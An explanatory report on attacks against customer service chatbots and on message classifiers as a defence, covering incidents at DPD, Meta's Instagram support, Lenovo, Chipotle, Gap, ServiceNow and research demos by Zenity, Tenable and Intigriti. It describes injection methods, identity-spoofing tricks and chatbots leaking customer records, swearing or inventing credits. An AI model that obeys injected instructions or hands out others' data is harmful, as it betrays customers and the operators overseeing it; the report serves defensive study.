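# Jailbreak attempts against customer service chatbots, and defences that classify messages and end conversations

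## What is a customer service chatbot, and what do people try to get out of it?

A customer service chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public to answer questions and, often, to act on accounts or orders. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). SecurityWeek's *Beware* explains that companies generally build their chatbots on a general-purpose model from a large AI firm and add their own instructions and restrictions.

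Such chatbots are common on ordinary websites. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of web pages for 17 chatbot plugins, which are add-ons that connect a website to a commercial language model. They found 10,417 sites with one of these plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so their count covers mostly small businesses, along with some universities, local governments and airports. In a spot check of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

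A customer service chatbot built on a general-purpose model can write code and poems as easily as it can explain a returns policy, and one with access to orders can reveal or change them. Some users try to exploit this by asking for other customers' data, the company's internal material, refunds they are not owed, or help with unrelated work. A common defence is a classifier, a model that reads each message and decides what kind of request it is. If a conversation looks suspect, the system then politely refuses the request, passes the conversation to a human, or ends it early.

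### The path of one message

Fernhill, an invented shop, sells camping gear online. Its assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's rules for the assistant resemble those for an online retailer's refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automatic graders for AI agents. The assistant must verify the customer's identity before acting on an order. Before issuing a refund, it must look up the order, read the refund policy for that item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate the case if the customer is not eligible.

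A customer, Mara, writes that her tent arrived with a broken pole and that she wants her money back. Her message takes this route:

1. Mara types into a chat window on Fernhill's site. Customer data enters here for the first time: her name, her order number and anything else she volunteers. If she has logged in, the site also has a record of which account is hers.
2. An input check examines the message. This is a guardrail, meaning any check on what enters or leaves the model, separate from the model's own training.
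3. Software places the system prompt, Fernhill's standing instructions, before Mara's message, and adds whatever she and the assistant have already written. Personal details from earlier in the chat come back in with that history.
4. Software searches Fernhill's documents for passages that bear on the question, here the returns policy, and adds them too. Engineers call this retrieval. A returns policy holds no customer data, but a document collection that includes old support tickets or product reviews does.
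5. The language model processes all of this text and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software look something up or carry out an action. In Mara's case it first requests her order record.
6. The order system runs the request and sends back the result. The most sensitive data enters at this point: names, addresses, purchases, perhaps payment details. Whose record comes back depends on what the order system checks before it answers.
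7. The model processes the result and may make further tool calls, one to confirm that the tent qualifies and another to pay the refund. Then it drafts a reply.
8. An output check examines the draft, and the reply appears in Mara's window.

Real systems differ in which of these parts they have. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, recommends screening and validating input, and removing personal information from output unless the task requires it and the company has authorised it. The guide suggests considering a separate classifier to route the customer's first question if the chatbot handles very varied work, but treats it as optional because the extra step can slow the reply. It also explains that tools are hard to avoid because retrieval from stored documents cannot supply live facts such as an account balance.

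Steps 4 to 7 can repeat many times for one message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as a loop in which each tool result is added to the input for the next round. Fernhill's instructions, Mara's complaint, the returns policy and the order record all end up in one text, although their sources deserve very different degrees of trust.

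Kaya and colleagues found that 8 of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, had the visitor's browser send the conversation history back with each new message. These plugins did not check whether anyone had altered the history, so a visitor with some technical skill could rewrite what the chatbot had said earlier. On 7 of the 8, the visitor could also add a message labelled as coming from the operator. The most widely used plugin fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

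### Why a model can confuse instructions with other text

A database keeps commands and data apart. When a website inserts a customer's surname into a properly built query, the database cannot run the surname as a command, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such separation. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise says in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that instructions and data do not reach the model through separate channels.

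Model makers do try to mark the difference by labelling each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to give the system prompt the most authority and tool results the least. The training has an effect. In tests of 11 commercial models, Kaya and colleagues found that hostile instructions generally worked less often under the user label than under a more privileged one.

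But the style of a text can also affect how a model treats it, whatever its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a small classifier to detect from a model's internal activity which label surrounded a piece of text. They used identical passages under different labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text, the passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. For Fernhill, this suggests that a message written like a staff instruction can carry some of the same weight.

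A jailbreak is a message or series of messages meant to make the chatbot break its operator's or maker's rules. Prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction even though its author had no authority to give one. The injection is direct if a user types it in the chat, and indirect if someone hides it in material the model processes, such as a web page or product review.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. For Kaya and colleagues, a jailbreak sets a user against the model's maker, while prompt injection also involves the business that built the application. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* distinguishes them by technique, with injection disguising an instruction as ordinary input and jailbreaking persuading the model to drop its safeguards. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks by the main user. A customer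 who types a false instruction to get around Fernhill's refund rules is doing both, and the choice of term matters little.

Whether the injection is direct or indirect matters far more. Suppose a stranger posts a review of the tent that contains text aimed at the assistant. Weeks later Mara asks whether the tent is waterproof, and the chatbot retrieves the review. A check on her message finds nothing, and ending her conversation would punish the wrong person. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 e-commerce sites with working chatbots and asked about complaints in the customer reviews. In 13 cases the chatbot gave details from a review, so outsiders' text was already reaching the model. The researchers planted nothing themselves, and they think 13% is probably an underestimate.

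### Four kinds of interaction

Most odd messages are not attacks. The Microsoft study *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses three yes-or-no tests to sort requests into four classes, and also tests how well classifiers perform. It begins with a profile of the chatbot: its purpose, the tasks it may do, the tools and data it may use, and when it must refuse or escalate. Fernhill's profile would let its chatbot answer questions about products, orders and returns, but access only the orders of the customer who is asking.

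The tests come in a fixed order. A message with an explicit attack objective, such as overriding instructions or gaining unauthorised access, is malicious. Otherwise, if the request fits the profile, it is benign. If it does not fit, the last test is whether the user is deliberately trying to use the chatbot for other work. Copty and colleagues call that class "abusive", though "repurposing" is a plainer word for it.

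| Class | Attack objective? | Fits the profile? | Deliberate misuse? | Example for Fernhill's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | No | Yes | – | Mara asks for a refund on her broken tent |
| Out-of-scope | No | No | No | A customer planning a trek asks which vaccinations to get |
| Repurposing | No | No | Yes | A user with no interest in camping has the assistant write a program for a coding course |
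| Malicious | Yes | Either | Either | A user asks for the delivery address on a neighbour's order |

Out-of-scope requests and repurposing differ in the user's intention, which a single message may not reveal. Someone who asks a shop's assistant to write a computer program may not know what the assistant is for. If the same person is refused and then disguises the request as a question about tents, the intention to repurpose the assistant is much clearer.

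The wording of a message doesn't determine its class either. A request for a short program that sorts a list of prices is benign for a programming tutor and at best out-of-scope for Fernhill. "What is the delivery address on this order?" is routine in a tool for warehouse staff. In Fernhill's public chat, the same question is benign if it comes from the person who placed the order and malicious if it comes from someone trying to find out where a stranger lives. Copty and colleagues give a clearer example: a security company's chatbot may properly analyse the text of a prompt injection, but a travel planner should not. The security chatbot's user passes the attack test because the objective is analysis, even though the text is hostile.

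The scheme can miss false claims, which matter to a shop. If a customer falsely writes that a parcel never came, the request fits the profile perfectly and shows no sign of attack, so a classifier given only the message would label it benign. The shop could detect the lie only by checking the delivery record.

The classes describe requests, regardless of how the chatbot responds. A malicious request does the shop very little harm if the chatbot refuses it.

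### What people want, and who bears the loss

An attacker who obtains another customer's data first harms that customer, who is not in the conversation and may never learn of it. IBM lists this among the possible effects of prompt injection, giving the example of a customer service chatbot tricked into revealing users' private account details. The company may then face complaints and legal claims, and it cannot make leaked details such as a home address private again.

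Some people try to extract the company's internal material, usually the system prompt, and the company bears the loss if they succeed. Kaya and colleagues tested 300 live chatbots that ran on the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, and forging the conversation history brought the total to 219. Of the prompts obtained, 76% were minor, non-sensitive variations on standard templates. Losing a prompt like that does little direct damage, though IBM points out that an attacker can use it as a model for more convincing false instructions. Retrieved documents can be more valuable. NIST warns that users can sometimes extract database rows, or passages from a document the chatbot was only supposed to summarise, just by asking for them.

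Unearned concessions cost the company money if the chatbot can issue them, and mislead customers if it can only promise them. The refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of tests for workplace agents, include both pressure and deception. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the small credit that the agent may offer. In another, the customer claims in a comment on the support ticket that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. A third asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of its tools can issue one. If the agent confirms it anyway, the customer is left expecting a credit that nobody has arranged to issue.

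Answering unrelated questions leaks no one's data and gives away no refunds, but the website's owner pays for every answer. Kaya and colleagues found that 97% of the system prompts they extracted included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's scope. Customers can lose out too if a chatbot runs on a fixed budget, because a stranger's programming homework could use it up and leave Mara without an answer. In the spot check, 13 of the 37 chatbots that were visible but did not work had exhausted their allowance with OpenAI, the model's supplier. The researchers do not trace this to misuse and suspect that many owners lack the expertise or money to keep a chatbot running.

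### DPD, January 2024

A chatbot can also embarrass a company without leaking anything. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the chatbot of the parcel company DPD about a missing parcel. According to Barrhead News, Beauchamp said that it could not give him any information about the parcel, pass him on to a human or give him the call centre's number. Out of frustration, he began to test what it could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that it told a joke, wrote a poem about its own uselessness and swore when he asked it to, after stating that it was not allowed to. Screenshots of the conversation drew more than a million views, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*.

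DPD disabled the AI part of the chatbot and blamed an error after a system update. SecurityWeek reports that others doubted this, because the output looked like the result of a jailbreak. Both could be true, since an update can remove a restriction and a user can then discover that it is gone. None of these reports describes any loss of customer data. The chatbot could not find Beauchamp's own parcel, so it was probably unable to expose other customers' parcel details.

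The conversation also moved between the four classes. Beauchamp's question about his parcel was benign, and his request for a joke was out-of-scope. His request that the chatbot swear is harder to classify. It was repurposing if he was only amusing himself at DPD's expense, or malicious if asking a chatbot to ignore a rule counts as overriding its instructions. A classifier that ended the chat at that point would have spared DPD some of the publicity, but it would also have cut off a customer with a real complaint, who wrote afterwards that he was "no closer to finding my parcel".

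## How can a conversation expose another customer's data?

Unlike DPD's chatbot, Fernhill's assistant can look up any order in the shop. Suppose a stranger wants Mara's home address, which is on her order. There are three routes to it:

- The system mistakes the stranger for Mara. The stranger types her email address, the shop accepts it as proof, and every later step treats the stranger as the customer. The assistant breaks no rule when it gives out the address.
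- The stranger persuades the assistant to misuse its access. Its connection to the order system covers every customer, and only the system prompt tells it to keep to the orders of the person in the chat. The stranger talks it out of that instruction.
- A browser runs the assistant's reply as code. The stranger gets the assistant to write a reply with a small program in it. When an employee opens the chat, the employee's browser runs the program, which gives the stranger a way into the shop's systems.

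Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who the user is, from authorisation, which determines what data the user may see and what actions they may take. When a chatbot mistakes a user for another customer, the cause is usually weak authentication. A user can persuade the chatbot to reveal another customer's data when authorisation depends on the model following its instructions and no other software blocks the lookup. Some of these attacks need no unusual wording, so a classifier that examines only the words of a message may miss them.

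### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026 attackers used the first route against thousands of Instagram users. Meta, which owns Instagram, had announced in March that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The chatbot could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, describes the fault in a tool for people who had lost access to their accounts. A user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. Meta's software should have compared that address with the one on file, but a bug kept it from doing so properly. As a result, it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

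Whoever received the link could set a new password. If the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, the attacker could then log in and potentially see the owner's contact details, date of birth, private messages and linked accounts. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Private messages include what other people wrote, so the damage may extend to users who kept control of their own accounts.

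In the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta put the total at 20,225 people and dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The total is probably an upper bound, because some of the logins attributed to intruders may have been the owners' own. In the Nebraska letter, Meta said it counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. That letter concerns 37 users in Nebraska, but SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total.

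*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives a larger figure from internal Meta documents. It reports that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and that hackers breached 20,000 of them and took over and changed more than 3,500 usernames. Two-factor authentication may have protected some of the other 14,000, though Isaac and Tan do not explain the difference.

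The dates are less certain than the official form suggests. Hackers had known of the flaw since March, according to MacRumors (2026), citing 404 Media. Instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Meta discovered the problem the same day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, announced a fix on 1 June. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

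Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. According to Android Authority, Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for taking apps apart, claims to have lost an account to hackers even though it had this protection. But the hackers who published the method said it failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security. Wong's attacker may have used another method.

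Some attackers wanted attention and posted pro-Iranian material on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Others wanted usernames to sell. The people who posted the video claimed the short usernames they had seized were worth more than half a million dollars.

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, however, Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and left its other products running.

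### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

Early reports blamed the chatbot for being easy to trick. Krebs on Security described instructions on how to "trick" it, and *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, described hackers repeatedly tricking it into handing over accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as easy to persuade.

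Meta disputes this. It wrote to Nebraska that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

What we know of the messages supports Meta's version of events, though Meta has a commercial reason to defend its agents, since it had just launched one for other businesses to use with their own customers. In a video that 404 Media describes, the attacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address, gives the username of the target account, promises to send the code, and says thank you. The only hostile part of the message is the false claim of ownership. It does not try to override an instruction or disguise the request. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in a blog post of 1 June that the case hardly qualified as prompt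 injection (Willison (2026)).

The attackers did use deception to get past the identity checks, though, and clever wording could not have replaced it. They used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home. MacRumors infers that Meta was treating location as a sign of ownership. In some cases the system asked for a selfie, and attackers apparently responded with fake video made from the target's own Instagram pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

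Still, the phrase "functioned as intended" understates the problem with the design. Meta chose to let a public chat start a password reset, with little except one comparison of addresses to keep a stranger out of the account. Malwarebytes calls the chatbot a "confused deputy", a security term from the 1980s for a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them, whether or not the program is easily deceived.

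Repairing the faulty comparison would have protected accounts better than training Meta's model to be more suspicious. If the bug had remained, an attacker with a plausible story would still have received some reset links from a more suspicious model. With the comparison repaired, the software would have blocked the link whatever the attacker persuaded the chatbot to believe.

### Could a message classifier have stopped it?

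A classifier that saw only the message would probably not have caught the request to link a new email address. The request would have looked benign, as would a false claim that a parcel never came. It was malicious only because the sender did not own the account, and the text contained no sign of that.

A real owner who had lost access to an old mailbox would write much the same thing. A classifier strict enough to stop the attackers would have turned away many of the people Meta built the tool for. That would have been a real loss for users. Meta told Isaac and Tan that the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts had risen by 30% in a year, with help from its automated agents.

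Meta could also have given the classifier the address on file, but ordinary software is better suited to comparing two addresses because it does so exactly every time, and a classifier would sometimes make mistakes. Ending suspicious conversations would have done little to help, because the attack needed only a few polite messages and gave no earlier warning.

Monitoring many conversations together had a better chance of detecting the attacks, because it could reveal a surge of resets sent to unfamiliar addresses, especially for short and valuable usernames. A single message can't show that pattern. Meta's total averages about 460 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May, though the attacks were probably concentrated near the end. Meta still took more than six weeks to discover them.

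An attacker can also obtain another customer's data through plain requests, without impersonating anyone. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes an AI travel agent that Tenable built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for making AI agents. The researchers filled its records with invented customers and card numbers. They gave the agent restrictive instructions and a lookup that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit each user to a single booking.

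When asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the lookup once for each number and returned all three customers' card details. The lookup did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person asking for it. A classifier might flag a request for consecutive numbers, but an attacker could ask for them one at a time, and a customer with three bookings could reasonably ask for all three together.

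### Other ways to pass for the customer

Meta's bug was one of many ways for a support system to mistake one person for another. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes several that De Ceukelaire found in working systems. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which businesses pay outsiders to report security flaws.

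Several of the flaws involve email. Many support chatbots also answer email, and some use the sender's address to identify the customer's account. A sender can forge that address. Mail systems have checks against this, but De Ceukelaire found chatbots that did not apply them properly. One accepted a forged address as proof that a message came from the victim. In some cases the attacker could also get a copy of the reply, which contained the victim's data.

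An email can carry more than one sender address, so a proper check on the sender does not help if the next program reads a different address. In one of the attacks that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the security check approved the attacker's address, but the agent used the victim's address and opened the victim's account.

An email from the customer's own mailbox may still contain someone else's words. Automatic out-of-office replies, for example, often repeat the subject line of the message they answer. If a stranger can trigger such a reply and have it sent to the support address, the chatbot receives a genuine email from the customer with the stranger's request in the subject line. Stricter sender checks would not reveal the problem, because the email did come from the customer's mailbox.

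A related flaw arises when two programs interpret the same email address differently. Email rules allow an address to contain comments, which mail software ignores. In one case, the mail system ignored such a comment and correctly authenticated the address as the attacker's. But the software that fetched customer profiles read the comment as a second address and returned the victim's profile, which the attacker was not authorised to see.

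Limits on guessing can fail in a similar way. One agent sent a code to the customer's email address before it would change a phone number, and it allowed only a few wrong guesses. When the attacker wrote the same address in a slightly different form, the agent treated it as a new address and allowed three more guesses. The attack works only if the code stays the same between attempts, as Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out, so issuing a new code each time prevents it.

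An attacker who runs out of guesses in the chat can also try the telephone. Automated phone lines often count failed attempts separately, and their checks may be weaker. Some identify callers by their phone number, which callers can fake. Others ask for the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities. De Ceukelaire took over one account by trying them until one worked, which even a perfectly secured chatbot would not have prevented.

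A human reviewer may not catch these attacks, because an email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version with different contents. An employee may see an ordinary password reset request while the AI agent processes the hidden version, and then approve an action without having seen the text that prompted it.

The research earned more than $50,000 in bounties over "just a few weekends". Businesses do not usually pay for flaws that don't exist, so the sum is good evidence that some real systems had serious ones. It is weak evidence of how common such flaws are, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give neither the number of systems tested nor the bounty for each flaw. Intigriti also benefits when companies decide that they need bug bounties.

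ServiceNow, whose software handles support requests inside many large organisations, had a comparable flaw. Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that the security firm AppOmni found that an attacker with no login could impersonate an employee to ServiceNow's Virtual Agent using only the employee's email address. The attacker could then have AI agents act with that employee's powers, even if the employee was an administrator. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). Virtual Agent is a workplace tool rather than a shop's chatbot, but ServiceNow made the familiar mistake of accepting an email address as proof of identity.

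### Persuading an agent with access to every customer

In the second route, the attacker does not need to impersonate anyone. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes such a test on a copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent in a promotional video in October 2024. The agent monitored an inbox for client requests, looked up each client's history, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details.

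Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified version. It connected the agent to Salesforce, a widely used database of customer records, and gave it a file that matched each customer account with an employee. The agent could also send email, and any message to its inbox triggered it, regardless of the sender.

The attack didn't require any employee to open or approve anything. Researchers at Zenity Labs first emailed the agent instructions that led it to reply with the names of its stored files. A similar message produced a list of its tools. They then used the file names to ask for the contents, and the agent emailed them the whole account file, which had about ten rows. Finally, they directed it to use its Salesforce tool, and it sent them dozens of customer records in a single email.

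The attack was easier because the agent's job was already to collect customer details and email them to someone. The attacker needed to change only which details it collected and who received them. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports that Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference, said such agents often have filters on their input and output but "no filter between the LLM and its tools".

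The attacker had to persuade the agent, but the agent could leak every customer's records only because its Salesforce connection could read them all. If the software had limited each lookup to the customer who sent the email, the same instructions would have produced only that customer's record.

The result may not apply to McKinsey's agent, because Zenity never attacked it and a simplified copy may lack protections that the original had. Zenity later called its demonstration agent "misconfigured" in an article promoting its own product. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the research "sobering" but admitted to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, saying that too many are overhyped.

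Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, rated it critical and issued a fix on 24 April. It also paid a bounty of $8,000. Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised prompt injections. The original messages stopped working, but Zenity expects attackers could get past the classifier by rewording the same instructions.

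Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a way to send such instructions into other customers' conversations. Some support systems give each case its own email address based on a sequential case number, so an attacker can guess a range of addresses and send one message to all of them. If a guessed address belongs to an open case, the agent may process the attacker's instructions together with that customer's correspondence and send the attacker a summary.

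### When a browser runs the reply as code

The third route exploits the page that displays the conversation. Web pages are written in HTML, which can include code for the browser to run as well as text. If a website displays a stranger's text without first making any code in it harmless, the visitor's browser may run that code. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, and websites had to guard against it long before they had AI chatbots. A chatbot's replies are a new source of untrusted text.

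Researchers at the news site Cybernews found this flaw in Lena, the computer maker Lenovo's customer service chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection*, 2025). They sent one message of about 400 characters that began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in a format that browsers treat as part of a web page. Lena's reply included code that made the browser send its session cookies, small pieces of data that show a website that the user has already logged in, to the researchers' server.

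At that point the researchers had captured cookies only from their own browser. But Lenovo's system saved the reply in the conversation history, so when the researchers asked for a human and an employee opened the conversation, the employee's browser ran the code too. According to Cybernews, an attacker with that employee's cookie could log in to the support platform without a password, and might then read other customers' current and past chats.

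This is a problem for any defence that sends suspect conversations to a human agent. A handoff is usually the cautious choice, but here it carried the attack from the customer's browser to the agent's, which had much greater access. A classifier might have detected the odd formatting instructions. The more dependable fix is for the page to display all chatbot output as plain text, so that the browser won't run any code in it even if the jailbreak succeeds.

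Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting flaw and told Cybernews it had fixed it. The researchers also thought attackers might be able to run commands on Lenovo's own computers, but they did not test this.

### Confirmed losses and demonstrations

Instagram is the only case here in which a company has confirmed that attackers reached real customers' accounts. Meta has confirmed far more about the resets than about what the intruders read or copied. The other cases show what attackers could have done. Tenable used invented data, and Zenity attacked its own copy of an agent. Real companies paid De Ceukelaire's bounties, but neither De Ceukelaire nor Ayoub reports criminal use of the flaws.

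It is less clear whether anyone exploited the flaws at Lenovo and ServiceNow. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, found no sign that criminals had obtained customer data, but CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* calls it unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before Cybernews reported it. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports no known exploitation of the ServiceNow flaw.

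The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. When a chatbot looks up the wrong customer's record, the database may log an ordinary request from an approved program, and the customer whose record was exposed sees nothing unusual. Instagram users were locked out of their accounts or saw strange posts on them, and Meta still took weeks to notice. A thief who only read addresses from a shop's order system would leave far fewer signs.

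Some reports overstate the risk. Zenity's researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of their Black Hat talk. Fisher wrote that 3,500 agents "remain open to similar prompt injection attacks". But the researchers had counted agents they could find, not agents they had broken into, and by then Microsoft had blocked the messages used in the demonstration. Some of the 3,500 may have had no customer data.

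## How do users draw chatbots into unrelated work or unearned concessions?

Even if Fernhill's assistant never opens a stranger's order, visitors could still misuse it. One might get it to discuss sex toys and then post the screenshots. Others might use it to write software at the shop's expense, or press it for a refund that the returns policy rules out.

CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), a trade press article on customer service, argues that a chatbot's lapse is a serious crisis of trust only if it involves pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. By that standard, the rude poem by DPD's chatbot was a nuisance. A wrongly promised refund would have been worse, though it might have drawn far less publicity.

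### Off-topic talk that embarrasses the company

In late 2025 the chatbot on clothing retailer Gap's website answered questions about intimacy products, sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to The Information. It ran on software from Sierra, a $10 billion start-up that supplies AI agents to other companies. Sierra apologised to Gap.

In EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, said a "bad actor" had been trying since the previous week to jailbreak the agents of more than a dozen Sierra clients. Sierra's abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the settings and the chatbot stayed online.

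This is the account of the vendor, Sierra, which blames a setting and an outsider rather than its product. Sierra could count only the attempts it noticed, so it would have missed any jailbreak at another client that evaded its detection and that nobody posted. EMARKETER also refers to "users" in the plural and to the "relative ease" with which they got around Gap's topic limits.

Even so, the account is plausible, and it should worry Sierra's customers, perhaps more than Sierra intended. The same protection apparently worked for a dozen companies but failed for another because of how it was configured. A shop that buys such a product therefore needs to test its own installation, since success at other companies doesn't mean the product is set up correctly there.

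Some chatbots answer off-topic questions without any jailbreak. A reporter for The Information asked the chatbots on two software companies' websites plain off-topic questions. The chatbot of Glean, which makes AI search tools, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people, and answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which helps developers manage code, suggested that first-time users of magic mushrooms take a smaller dose. In the four-class scheme, these questions would be out-of-scope requests if an innocent person asked them. The answers about injuries and drugs matter more than the one about vodka because a reader might be harmed by acting on them.

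A chatbot can also embarrass its company without being manipulated by a user. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". Woolworths traced this to lines that its staff had probably written to make Olive more personable, and removed them. In 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin". CX Foundation lists both cases alongside the jailbreaks, but a check on incoming messages would not have prevented either, because the customers had written nothing wrong. Only better instructions or a check on the chatbots' replies could have helped.

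### Chipotle and the free coding assistant

People who repurpose a chatbot usually want something they would otherwise pay for, such as programming help. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that coding accounts for more than 70% of the recurring revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer service chatbot built on a similar model may offer some of the same help for free.

In March 2026, users discovered that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could answer programming questions and write Python code. One widely shared example came from Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, which makes tools for testing AI agents. Amazon had the same problem that month. A user on X advertised Amazon's customer support as a way to use Anthropic's Claude for free, and an analyst found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still going off topic when CX Foundation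 published its article on 24 March. By then, according to the article, Chipotle had already stopped customers from having unrelated conversations with Pepper.

Anyone using Pepper in the chat window had to type each question and copy out the answer. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, a developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with the service behind it and wrote software that let other programs use the service directly. They could do so without an API key, the secret code that paid AI services usually use to identify and bill customers. Soltan called the result "free inference via fast food", inference being the work of running a model.

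Rob Dezendorf, a self-described creative technologist in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, a free coding program, and gave it Chipotle's colours. He released the combination in early June as ChipotlAI Max. It soon had 824 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and dozens of people had copied it to adapt. The project page, quoted in Downes's *ChipotlAI-Max* (2026), described Pepper as "still live" and listed Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA among the next targets.

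Chipotle's service was flawed because it accepted requests from programs other than Chipotle's own. Some of the website plugins described earlier made a related mistake when they trusted the visitor's browser to send back an unaltered chat history. In both cases, the company did not control the software that sent the requests. An outside program could have left out any topic restrictions that Chipotle placed in the chat window, but restrictions on Chipotle's server would have applied to every request.

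That might explain why Chipotle had to repair the chatbot twice. CX Foundation reported a fix in March, yet the outside program worked in June. Gizmodo reports that the company then quickly changed Pepper so that nobody could use the service this way again. The first fix may have covered only the chat window, or it may have been a weak one that users learned to get round, but neither article confirms either explanation.

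Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke but met a real demand, because many programmers can't afford AI coding tools. Subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, started at $20 a month, and the price rose quickly with heavy use. Lawful free tools may reduce that demand. In August 2026 the coding company Replit launched a free mode that runs on one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’*.

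### Is repurposing illegal?

ChipotlAI Max prompted speculation that Dezendorf had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers. Joseph DeMarco, a privacy and cybercrime lawyer, did not consider it hacking and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Chipotle offers Pepper free to everyone, and nobody had guessed a password.

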